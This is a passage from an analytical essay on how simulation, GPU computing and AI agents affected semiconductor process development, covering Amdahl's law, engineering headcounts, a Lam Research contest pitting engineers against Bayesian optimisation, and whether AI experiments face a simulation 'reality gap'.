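The last figure is the most useful for judging what a chipmaker gained, because it describes actual use at constant spending. However, it comes from a supplier that published it without explaining the method. The difference between 57 times and 20–50% could come from the price of GPUs, from work that still runs on CPUs, or from TSMC's use of the new capacity for harder corrections. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

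### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from faster analysis in a wafer cycle, applies to faster mask computing too. If a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, of which 30 are computing, and the computing becomes 40 times faster. The 30 days shrink to less than one, but the other 70 remain, so the cycle takes about 71 days and is only 1.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast computing would raise that only to 1.43. The 29% saving in this example happens to lie within the range reported for TSMC, but the 30% share is invented, so the match doesn't explain TSMC's result.

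The same limit applies inside the correction software. Predicting the image takes about half the running time of OPC, so a GPU that did this instantly would only double the overall speed. The rest is mostly geometry, such as finding where shapes overlap and checking that neighbouring edges are far enough apart. GPUs are less suited to this work, and NVIDIA had to redesign the algorithms for these tasks. To make the whole job 57 times faster, the programmers had to speed up steps that took more than 98% of the original running time.

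The AI model in the experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues is another example. It predicts a nearly correct mask at the start, which halves the number of rounds. The job becomes 1.7 times faster rather than twice as fast, which implies that nearly a fifth of the original time went on work that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

Steps other than computing also delay masks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, the lithographer Harry Levinson named inspection and repair as the biggest technical bottleneck. He said mask writing used to cause a large part of the delay, but newer multi-beam machines had improved it. Germain Fenger of Synopsys described the bottleneck as a loop of computing, mask making and wafer tests. Faster computing shortens only one part of that loop.

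### Spending the savings on a larger task

Chipmakers can also use faster computing to attempt corrections that were previously impractical. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, the GPU software without the AI model ran 34 times as fast as the CPU version when both corrected the mask only for perfect focus. They then used the GPUs to correct for three focus conditions, which they considered too computationally demanding for CPUs. This reduced the speedup to 14 times but produced a mask that tolerated larger errors in focus.

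Cheaper computing lowers the total bill only if the task doesn't grow too much. Suppose that correcting a layer on CPUs costs 100. With the paper's 5.7-fold saving, it costs about 18 on GPUs. Correcting for the three focus conditions takes about 2.4 times as much computing, which raises the cost to about 42, still less than half the original. Full inverse lithography typically takes about ten times as much computing as OPC. If GPUs reduced its cost by the same factor, it would cost about 175, which is more than the original correction cost on CPUs.

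Singh expects leading foundries to make this move. Researchers had described inverse lithography for two decades, he writes, but the calculation took too long to apply accurately to a whole chip. But chipmakers may not use it everywhere, because more computing isn't worth paying for once a mask prints well enough. In the Semiconductor Engineering discussion, Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron said manufacturers were applying curved shapes only to the most complex patterns, which gave them most of the benefit while keeping file sizes under control.

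AI laboratories may respond to cheaper computing in much the same way. If training runs became five times cheaper, a laboratory could do the same research for a fifth of the money, but it could also train larger models or test ideas it had set aside as too expensive. Its spending on experiment compute might then stay the same or rise. The incentive to take on larger tasks could be stronger than in lithography, because an AI laboratory has no equivalent of a mask that already prints well enough.

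## Did engineering headcount fall, or did the work move to simulation?

The chip industry's workforce grew as simulation spread, but there seems to be no public count of the engineers who work on TCAD or OPC. Chipmakers usually report only their total staff and research spending. Judging by those totals, a collapse in engineering jobs is very unlikely, but they cannot show how much labour simulation saved or how many engineers moved from wafer experiments to computer models.

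TSMC's published staff figures divide its 90,557 employees into managers, professionals, technicians, and a group of assistant engineers and clerical staff. Engineers who calibrate simulators and engineers who adjust etching machines presumably both count as professionals, so the figures would stay the same if a few hundred of them moved from one job to the other.

### Simulation as a job

Simulation creates work as well as saving it. Stettler, who worked in Intel's process modelling department, explained in *Device and process modeling* (2014) that Intel had had TCAD engineers in its process development groups since its founding. Their work had changed a great deal over the previous 20 years. They had begun to simulate individual atoms and concentrate on defects, and they had to connect these slow, rigorous methods to older, faster ones. Because the new methods were added to the old ones,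 better simulators did not necessarily need fewer people.

In one job advertisement, *TCAD Software Research Engineer/Scientist*, Intel recruited for two separate jobs that a chipmaker relying on wafer experiments alone would not need, one applying simulators and the other developing the software. For both jobs, Intel preferred candidates with research experience in subjects such as quantum transport, the movement of electrons through structures so small that their wave behaviour matters.

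Guichard and colleagues, who work for the TCAD vendor Silvaco, write that a simulation engineer's job "has exploded in complexity" since the software's early days. Employers now expect one engineer to keep up with new materials and transistor designs and to be proficient in simulating quantum effects and optical components. In computational lithography, Buehler-Garcia of Synopsys thought a lack of available engineers could put chipmakers' shorter development schedules at risk.

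Silvaco and Synopsys both sell remedies for the shortage, so they benefit if customers believe in it. Silvaco offers a "digital twin", an AI model that a specialist trains on simulations and factory data so that process engineers can use it on their own. Synopsys offers AI agents that plan, calibrate and check lithography models. Even a real shortage wouldn't prove that simulation teams had grown, because employers can struggle to fill vacancies in a shrinking profession if staff retire faster than universities train replacements.

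### Staff and spending across the industry

In *One in a Million*, Aasholm counted 914,000 employees at chip companies in 2025. His figure covers everyone on the payroll, including salespeople and factory operators, but leaves out many private Chinese companies, which he thinks employ about 140,000 more.

How fast this workforce grew depends heavily on the period. In the mid-2010s, chip companies added only 1.3% to their staff each year while their revenue grew by 8%. The gap had nearly closed by the peak of the business cycle in 2022, when staff growth reached 7.6% a year, almost as fast as revenue. Staff growth then slowed to 1.6% after the low point of 2023. Aasholm considered whether better manufacturing tools and AI-assisted chip design had reduced the need for staff, but he saw no sudden change in productivity. Leaving out Nvidia, whose sales of AI chips distort the average, revenue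 per employee grew by 1.3% a year from one cycle's peak to the next, and by only 0.3% from trough to trough.

Revenue per employee is a crude measure of how much labour simulation saved. It rises when chip prices rise, and simulation engineers are a small part of the workforce. A company could halve the labour in its process experiments and hardly change the ratio. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that computing let the whole industry grow without hiring.

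Companies that make chipmaking equipment expanded faster. Their manufacturing staff grew by 8% a year from 2012, compared with 1.3% for chipmakers. Some process development work may therefore have moved from chipmakers to their suppliers. But the suppliers' growth also matched the growth in the chip industry's revenue, so they may simply have been building more machines. Aasholm does not try to explain the difference.

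TSMC's own figures are more useful in one respect, because they separate professionals from technicians and include research spending.

| TSMC | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending | NT$204 billion | NT$246 billion | +21% |
| Revenue | NT$2,894 billion | NT$3,809 billion | +32% |
| All employees | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
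| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |

TSMC hired professionals much faster than technicians in a year when it reported using AI to analyse yields, control processes, detect equipment failures and inspect wafers for defects. Automation of routine factory work would produce this pattern, but so would a change in what the company was building, and one year of data is too little to tell which. Research spending rose twice as fast as the number of professionals. Some of that money would have gone on wafers, equipment and computing, and some on higher pay.

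TSMC's research spending also fell from 7.1% to 6.5% of revenue. Revenue had grown by a third because customers bought more, so the lower share does not mean that research became more efficient. TSMC budgeted around 7% again for 2026.

### Research effort behind Moore's law

A longer series comes from economists who estimated how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, concluded that the effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They define

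research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

and treat the growth rate of transistor counts as a constant 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. If it takes 18 times as many researchers to sustain the same growth, each of them is one-eighteenth as productive. That is an average decline of 6.8% a year.

The "effective number of researchers" measures research spending, not headcount. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. If the average graduate earns $100,000, a company that spends $100 million on research has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 400 people and spends the other $60 million on wafers, machines and computers.

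The measure therefore cannot show whether simulation replaced engineers. If the same company dismissed 100 of its 400 engineers and used the 10 million dollars it saved to buy computing, it would still have 1,000 effective researchers. The 18-fold rise shows that chip companies put far more resources into research, but not how they divided those resources between people and computers.

The size of the rise depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold increase when they included only the part of each company's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold increase when they used a broader count. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, but Intel was a very young company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of their estimate of the industry's research spending. They also acknowledge that the rise would look too steep if their records missed more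 research in the early years than in the later ones.

The blog Nintil re-examined the data in 2020 and questioned the choice of companies. Intel dominated the spending, while its rival AMD had improved its processors much more per dollar. Nintil suggested that some companies may have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But when it counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, research effort still rose 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 11% a year, compared with 7% in the original estimate. Some of the rise reflects TSMC's growth from a small base, since it was a young company in 1995.

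Other critics accept that the effort increased but dispute what it means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original. The next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more researchers. On this view, a constant percentage growth rate is the wrong standard for judging their productivity.

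Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find, using 45 years of data on patents by American firms. Over time, firms obtained more patents per unit of research input but grew less for a given growth in patents. This undermines the claim, as long as patents are a fair measure of ideas. However, the study covers the whole economy and concerns what researchers produced, so it gives no reason to doubt that chip companies spent much more on research.

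### A headcount series from chip design

The closest thing to a count of simulation engineers comes from chip design, where verification engineers check, largely by simulation, that a circuit's logic works as intended before anyone manufactures it. Siemens, which sells verification software, has commissioned regular surveys of these projects. One of them, *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, found that the average peak number of design engineers on a project grew by 2.7% a year between 2007 and 2022, while the number of verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year. Over those 15 years, the number of design engineers grew by a factor of about 1.5 and the number of verification engineers by about 2.5.

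By 2022 an average project had about as many verification engineers as designers, and some processor projects had five verification engineers per designer. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification. A project with ten of each would therefore devote the equivalent of about 15 full-time engineers to checking the design and five to creating it. As simulation spread in this part of the industry, the number of people doing it increased greatly.

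Most of that increase came before 2014. An earlier Siemens survey found that the number of verification engineers grew 12.8% a year between 2007 and 2014, enough to multiply it by 2.3. If both surveys are right, the number rose by only about 6% over the next eight years, less than 1% a year. Verification tools may have begun to save more labour after 2014, or companies may have been unable to find or afford more engineers. The respondents also differed between surveys, which could account for some of the change.

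The extra engineers did not make designs more reliable. In Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), only 14% of projects produced a working chip at the first attempt, the lowest share in two decades. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a further decline. It also reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. The organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so comparing these results with earlier ones is risky. But the results are consistent with designs becoming complicated faster than engineers and simulators could check them.

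Process simulation may not have followed the same course as verification. TCAD engineers have to calibrate their simulators against test wafers, whereas verification engineers compare a design with a written specification. That might make TCAD work harder to automate, but nobody can check without a count of TCAD engineers.

### Three explanations for the growth

Companies may have used less labour on each question while asking many more questions. Suppose a team answers 100 questions a year about a manufacturing process, and each takes an engineer ten hours, for a total of 1,000 hours. Better software then cuts the time per question to two hours, and the team starts asking 1,000 questions a year. The work now takes 2,000 hours, so the company needs twice as many engineers.

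Rising employment therefore does not rule out labour savings within a task. Total hours are the number of questions multiplied by the hours per question, and a payroll shows only the total. With an 80% saving per question, the number of questions has to increase fivefold before total hours return to their original level. If it had only tripled in the example, the team would have worked 600 hours and the company could have cut its staff by 40%. Staff numbers at AI companies likewise can't show, on their own, how much labour each task takes.

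Whether total hours rise or fall depends on what economists call elasticity. If the number of questions is proportional to h^−ε, where h is the hours needed for each question and ε is the elasticity, total hours are proportional to h^(1−ε). When h falls, total hours rise if ε is greater than 1 and fall if it is less than 1. In the example, h falls fivefold and the number of questions increases tenfold, so ε is about 1.43.

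That calculation assumes that companies ask more questions because each one now takes less time to answer. They may also ask more because the technology has become harder, as the flat savings from TCAD suggest, in which case they would have needed the answers anyway. If the team in the example had needed to answer 1,000 questions with the old software, it would have worked 10,000 hours. Whether simulation saved the company 8,000 hours or added 1,000 depends on what the company would have done without the new software. It might have hired more engineers or given up on the node.

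Engineers used simulation to answer new kinds of questions, as well as more of them. HPCwire's *Moore’s Law* (2016) describes simulations at Intel that calculate the current through a transistor from quantum mechanics. For one of the devices, calculating a curve with ten points would take nearly 15 years on a single processor core, and still five and a half days if 1,000 cores could share the work perfectly. Cheaper computing made such a calculation practical, and an engineer then had to set it up and interpret the result. Most of this work was probably new, rather than work engineers had previously done by hand or on wafers.

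Simulation and engineers may also be complements, so that a company with more computing needs more people to use it. If one engineer can prepare and interpret 50 simulations a week, a company with enough computers for 500 needs ten engineers. If it doubles its computing, it needs 20, and without the extra ten, half of its computers stand idle. The labour per question doesn't fall in this case, so the engineers' attention limits how many simulations are worth running.

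The way chipmakers use simulation tools offers some support for the view that the work moved to simulation. Intel put its TCAD engineers in the process groups, where they could work directly with the people running experiments. Someone who knows the process also has to notice when a simulator gives physically implausible results. In Buehler-Garcia's talk, building a lithography model takes 12 to 48 cycles of calibration and assessment. If engineers have to judge the outcome of each cycle, a faster computer won't remove that work.

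To promote their AI products, the vendors warn that a shortage of engineers is holding chipmakers back, which implies that computing alone can't make up for missing people. But they also promise that AI will do part of the engineers' work. Synopsys lists a sevenfold productivity gain in tuning the settings for masks, among examples it selected itself. If that means each recipe takes one-seventh of the labour, chipmakers would need seven times as many recipes to keep the same number of engineers busy. Computing could thus complement engineers while they have to supervise it, and become more of a substitute once software can do the supervising.

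Finally, the work may have moved between employers and between types of job. A chipmaker that buys simulation software relies on programmers and physicists at companies such as Silvaco and Synopsys. If the chipmaker employs 100 fewer process engineers while its equipment supplier hires 60 people and its software supplier hires 50, it records a loss of 100 jobs even though the industry has gained ten. Both types of job can also exist within one company, as at Intel, which has separate positions for people who use simulators and people who develop them.

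Some engineering work has moved for reasons unrelated to simulation. AMD once made its own chips but now has TSMC make them, so process engineering that used to appear in AMD's figures appears in TSMC's. Work has also shifted between continents. According to Aasholm, chip companies and foundries have added staff since 2015 at 5.5% a year in Asia, 3.6% in Europe and 2.6% in the Americas. American employment figures alone would understate the industry's growth and might make work moved abroad look like savings from software.

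### Evidence that could tell them apart

Companies could test whether simulation saved labour by comparing the number of simulations in their software logs with the hours engineers recorded for them on timesheets. If hours per simulation fell but the number of simulations rose faster, that would support the explanation that engineers ran more simulations because each one took less of their time. If hours per simulation stayed level while computing and staff grew together, complementarity would be more likely.

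Hours spent on simulation in 1995 and 2025 are hard to compare because the tasks differ. An engineer may spend ten hours on a simulation in either year, but the later one could cover a far more complicated transistor. A fairer test would have engineers model the same old transistor to the accuracy its original developers achieved, some using the software of the time and others using current tools. The difference in hours would measure the labour saved on that task, but not how many new tasks the better tools had made worthwhile.

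Chipmakers' purchases of GPUs offer another way to test whether computing replaces engineers. If a company gave some of its OPC teams much faster computers a year before the others, it could compare how many engineers each team needed for masks of similar difficulty. Fewer engineers on the better-equipped teams would suggest that computing had replaced labour. If those teams needed more engineers, something else must have changed, such as the number of corrections they attempted. The company would also have to record whether computers stood idle because nobody was available to set up the work, which would be direct evidence that engineers were the constraint.

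To find out how much work moved, researchers would need employment records that track people and their jobs across companies. These would show whether process engineers who left chipmakers went to toolmakers and software vendors, retrained in simulation, or left the industry. Company headcounts can't show this, and neither can research spending, because a chipmaker that pays a supplier for simulation may be buying the labour of engineers it once employed.

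## How well do algorithms do when they choose the experiments?

When a chipmaker simulates an etch instead of processing a wafer, an engineer still decides what to simulate. In automated research, a computer would make that decision too. The closest test of this in chipmaking is a contest at Lam Research, an etching equipment maker, where engineers and algorithms tried to develop the same manufacturing step as cheaply as possible. On their own, the algorithms beat the best engineer in fewer than 5% of attempts. When that engineer did the early work and an algorithm finished it, the typical cost fell by half.

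### The contest

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) asked the players to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. A recipe has 11 settings, including pressure, electrical power, gas flows and temperature. Players submitted one or more recipes at a time, and a simulator returned six measurements of each hole and a picture of its cross-section.

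*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reprints the six targets that a winning recipe had to meet. The hole had to be 2,250 to 2,750 nanometres deep and 190 to 210 nanometres wide, both at the top and at its widest point, and its width could differ by at most 15 nanometres between top and bottom. The etch also had to remove at least 100 nanometres a minute and leave at least 350 nanometres of the protective coating. When Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes, only about one met all six targets.

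Each recipe cost players $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the equipment. The charges were hypothetical but reflected real costs. The player who reached the target at the lowest total cost won.

The participants were three senior process engineers with PhDs and more than seven years' experience, three junior ones with PhDs and less than one year's experience, and three people with no relevant experience. The best senior engineer spent $105,000. Gu and colleagues give the number of trials as 84, which fits the engineers' average of four recipes per batch, since 84 recipes in 21 batches would cost exactly $105,000. Senior engineers made the same progress as junior ones for about half the money.

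### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a recipe

The algorithms all used Bayesian optimisation, a common method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. Each algorithm starts with the results of a few trials, often random ones, and fits a statistical model to them. The model predicts the result of any untried recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function combines the two into a score. The algorithm tests the recipe with the best score, adds the result to its data, refits the model and chooses again.

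In the contest, each algorithm reduced the measurements to a single number, the distance from the target. The most successful one scored recipes with a lower confidence bound, which in its usual form is

a(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x)

Here μ is the predicted distance from the target for recipe x, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The algorithm picks the recipe with the lowest score. Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, while recipe B has a predicted distance of 7 and an uncertainty of 4. If κ is 1, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so the algorithm tests B, which is riskier than A but might turn out much better. If κ is 0.5, A scores 4.5 and B scores 5, so it tests A.

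The other two algorithms used expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe is predicted to beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. The algorithms also used different statistical models. The most successful one used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are less certain for recipes further from those already tested.

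Each algorithm began with 32 random recipes spread across the permitted ranges, then chose one recipe at a time. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run that reached $105,000 without success. That left enough money for an algorithm to choose 20 to 36 recipes itself, depending on whether the first 32 counted as 32 batches or one.

### What the engineer contributed

Only 13 of the 300 unaided runs beat the expert. The researchers let one unsuccessful run continue, and it reached the target after spending $739,000, about seven times as much as the expert.

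They then tried a strategy called "human first–computer last". The algorithm started with the expert's early results instead of random recipes. The expert also narrowed the range of each setting, and the algorithm made all the remaining choices. They tested five handover points along the expert's path, from A, the earliest, to E, the latest. The table gives the share of runs whose total cost, including the expert's spending before the handover, was less than the expert's $105,000.

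| Method | Alone | With the expert's help, handover at A |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured model | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |
| Random recipes | Under 0.2% | 13% (narrower ranges only) |

Random recipes within the expert's ranges thus did slightly better than the best algorithm alone. The expert had cut the pressure range, for example, from 5–120 millitorr to 12–30, and had fixed one setting entirely. Multiplying the reductions in the ten remaining ranges gives a search space about one thirty-thousandth of its original size. In this smaller space, 0.27% of random recipes met the target, roughly 90 times the share in the original space, although the original share is based on about one success. At this stage, the expert's narrowing of the ranges therefore helped at least as much as a good search algorithm.

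At point A, handing over to an algorithm was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. The best point for all three algorithms was C, where the Gaussian process reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a presentation by one of the study's authors, also reports a 99% success rate, probably for point C.

After C, the total cost rose again because the expert's additional data cost more than it saved the algorithms. Suppose an expert has spent $30,000 and an algorithm could finish the job for $22,000. If the expert continues to $60,000 and the algorithm still needs $20,000, the extra $30,000 of human work has reduced the algorithm's spending by only $2,000.

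The engineers did well early because they knew roughly how each setting affects a plasma. In 95% of their recipes they changed only one or two settings at a time, which made the results easier to interpret. Near the target, they struggled to meet all six requirements together. A change that corrects the width of the hole may spoil its depth, so several settings have to change at once. The algorithms routinely changed several settings together but could not explain their choices. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find such recipes hard to accept and to be tempted to step in when one looks like a waste of money.

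An experiment on real equipment suggests that engineers can also learn from an algorithm's results. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Bayesian optimisation tuned four settings for growing a crystal film, and the researchers extracted a rule from the data. A person following that rule then adjusted one setting at a time and came close to the algorithm's best result in 58 runs. Lam's problem had 11 settings, so changing them one at a time may have been less of a handicap here.

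### How far the contest carries over

The simulator reproduced the general trends of real etching data, but a recipe that won the game might fail in a real machine. This limitation matters less than it would in a study of etching, because the contest compared ways of searching for recipes. But real wafers and equipment vary more than the simulator did, and Kanarik and colleagues list noise and drift among the factors that could change the best handover point.

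The rules also favoured the engineers in some respects. They saw pictures of the holes, which the algorithms did not use. They paid about $1,250 per recipe because they spread the batch charge over four recipes, while testing an algorithm's recipes one at a time cost $2,000 each. At $2,000 each, the expert's 84 recipes would have cost $168,000. An algorithm could propose four recipes at once, but it would then choose three of them without the result of the first.

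The expert spent the least of the six engineers, so the algorithms faced a harder standard than an average engineer would have set. Because the researchers stopped nearly every run at $105,000, nobody knows how many of the algorithms' runs would have beaten the junior engineers.

But the score ignored waiting time. An algorithm that tests 20 recipes one at a time waits for results 20 times, about as often as the expert did when testing 84. Gottscho estimates that electron microscopy of deep, narrow holes takes 12 to 120 hours per cycle, so a cheaper search could easily be slower. The researchers also found the best handover point only after trying five. A company would have to choose one in advance, and if it chose A, it would probably lose money.

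The result depends most on the price of an experiment. According to Gottscho, a recipe costs $1,000 and takes half a day in the laboratory, but costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes in the simulator. The $739,000 run must have tested about 370 to 385 recipes, which would cost around $40 at the simulator's price. An unaided algorithm would then be acceptable, since it would not be worth paying an experienced engineer to save $40. Having an engineer start the search is valuable when trials are expensive, as they are on wafers. Lam still needs many wafer trials. Electronics360 reports that Lam's laboratories support more than a million experiments a year and that the company plans to raise their capacity by more than half.

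### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Lam's algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. A system that starts with some might not need an engineer to begin the search. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, trained a neural network on examples of recipes and results before giving it a similar etching task. It found a suitable recipe in five trials, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the five trials don't include the training examples and the group used artificial data designed to resemble Lam's.

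Language models could get their prior knowledge from published science instead. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this on a simulated process that deposits a film one thin layer at a time. Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 chose how long to expose the surface to each of two gases. They usually needed 10 to 15 experiments when given a first guess, about as many as human experts report for such processes. Without a guess, the o3 agent needed an average of 21 experiments on one process, and simple hints reduced this to around 14.

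The task had only two settings, however, and the agents were much less reliable when the process did not behave as expected. Growth normally levels off once the exposure is long enough. Yanguas-Gil added a reaction that made the film keep growing, and the o3 agent detected it in only three to six of ten runs, depending on the size of the effect. It tended to fail to detect this when it had not tried long exposures. For routine cases, he saw no significant advantage of the agents over conventional algorithms.

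One physical experiment came closer to replacing the human at the start of the search. In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the literature on a new crystalline material, then set the search ranges and propose the first trials. Bayesian optimisation chose the later trials. Of the first 36 films, nine were among the best available trade-offs between three measures of quality, compared with three of 36 when the first trials were spread evenly over wider ranges. The advantage lasted through the later rounds. The language model may have helped mostly by narrowing the ranges, which also explained part of the expert's advantage at Lam. The researchers ran each method only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

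It is less clear that language models learn from the experiments as they go. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), agents searching for genes with a particular effect did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones. On one dataset, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones, apparently by relying on prior knowledge. More recent models seem better at using results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), every language model tested on a similar problem did worse without the earlier results, although a system trained specifically to use such feedback did better still.

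Prior knowledge can also be wrong. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), specialists reviewed a language model's initial assumptions about how to tune software and corrected some of them in five of nine cases. Without such checks, the model's suggestions barely improved on a good conventional search. Records of earlier experiments may also improve the starting point. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving language models such records raised the correlation between their ranking of untried AI experiments and the actual ranking from 0.51 to 0.77.

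These studies suggest that a language model can supply some of what Lam's expert did, at least on smaller problems that resemble published work. The most direct test would be to repeat Lam's contest with a language model, but no one appears to have published an attempt. A new process node would be harder for a language model, because the relevant knowledge is often a trade secret or doesn't exist yet.

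### Agents that calibrate simulators

Software companies now propose to automate calibration too. In the 2026 talk by Buehler-Garcia, Synopsys presented five AI agents for building lithography models. One plans the model, another chooses its form, a third checks the measurements and requests new ones, a fourth fits the model, and a fifth assesses its predictive accuracy and speed. The agents would run the loop of 12 to 48 cycles themselves, drawing on earlier models and the company's established methods.

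Synopsys describes the agents as autonomous but labels the loop "human accessible", along with the sequence from measurement to validation and a final check against more rigorous simulation. The label means that engineers can inspect these steps, but leaves unclear whether they must approve them. That greatly affects how much labour is saved. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing each cycle would spend 12 to 48 hours on a model, while one who reviews only the finished model might spend an hour. This is still a vendor's plan, and the talk includes no results for these agents.

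Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement for TCAD in *Agentic TCAD Calibration Workflow for Oxide Semiconductor Transistors*, using an agent to fit a simulator to measurements of a real transistor. The agent compared the simulated and measured currents, searched the software manual and the scientific literature for likely causes of the differences, and proposed a change. A person checked that the change made physical sense and approved it before the simulator ran. The system kept the change only if the fit improved.

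Five changes reduced the overall error 14-fold compared with the uncalibrated model. Without further fitting, the calibrated model also predicted the behaviour of a transistor twice the length, with an error of at most 46 millivolts in the voltage at which it switches on. The researchers had to recalibrate the model for a transistor with a different chemical composition. Comparing the calibrated and uncalibrated models doesn't show whether the agent did better or faster than an engineer would have.

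Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, divided the work much as Lam did, but used a language model instead of an engineer. The language model proposed physically plausible parameters for an etching simulator while there were few results to learn from. Once there were enough results, a statistical model screened more candidates, and the full simulator tested those that passed. The group needed only a few real measurements but had to calibrate the simulator separately for each recipe.

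An agent has also outperformed Bayesian optimisation at writing the instructions for OPC, the routine correction of masks. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 20 small layouts, with ten trials for each. The agent reduced the average worst error in the position of a printed edge from 20.2 to 10.5 nanometres, while Bayesian optimisation reduced it to 19.8. But the agent could write new rules for particular shapes, while Bayesian optimisation could only adjust settings chosen in advance.

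That freedom doesn't explain the whole difference. Six other language-model agents could write the same rules and still ended between 17.1 and 19.0 nanometres. Li and colleagues' system differed mainly in how it supplied the agent with process knowledge and feedback. A version that kept no record of its earlier trials still reached about 12.1 nanometres, so most of the improvement did not depend on that record. But every version started with process manuals and engineering guidance, and Li and colleagues did not compare any of them with an engineer.

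## Does an AI experiment have a reality gap?

When an agent tunes an etching recipe in a simulator, someone still has to process a wafer before a factory can rely on the result. But an agent that changes a method for training AI models can run the training itself and measure the outcome. Because the training run produces an actual model, an AI experiment has no reality gap in this narrow sense. Gaps appear when a laboratory uses the result to predict something else, such as how a larger model would perform or how the same model would behave outside the test.

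### Experiments that produce what they study

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a distinctive feature of AI is that the field "produces the very artifacts it studies". Researchers can also train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, whereas practical and ethical constraints prevent this kind of iteration in medicine. AI researchers can get meaningful results without waiting for a factory or fitting physical equations.

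The loop can also run without manual work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, wrote the code and ran the training. The researchers dropped only 19 of the ideas, because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. The results were also easy to reproduce. When two different models each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 ideas produced the same or nearly the same score both times, including 25 that produced exactly the same score. A process engineer could not expect such close agreement between two batches of wafers, because etching machines drift over time.

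Computer-checked mathematics is the limiting case. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. About 20 such efforts, one after another, would fit into a chipmaker's three-month wafer cycle.

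According to Scientific American, the Lean check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. A simulator's prediction has to be tested on a wafer because the simulator leaves things out. Lean checks the whole proof, so a larger or more realistic trial couldn't add anything. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. The proof is also about the equations, not real water. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the result marks a point where the equations stop describing real fluids. Finding out what a real fluid does there would take a physical experiment.

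People also steered the search. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he was using with a colleague. OpenAI denies this.

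The computing was also expensive. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. They produced 300 billion across all the problems they tried. The programmer Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at 6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose costs are unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that its executives also spoke of "millions of dollars". Almost all of the money paid for AI labour, since testing a proof requires no training runs.

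### Why an AI laboratory cannot simulate its way out

Most AI research needs training runs, which puts it at a disadvantage to chipmaking. A chipmaker can replace an expensive wafer with a cheaper calculation, but exactly simulating a training run would mean doing the same computation as the run itself. To save computing, a laboratory has to do a smaller run or predict the result without training.

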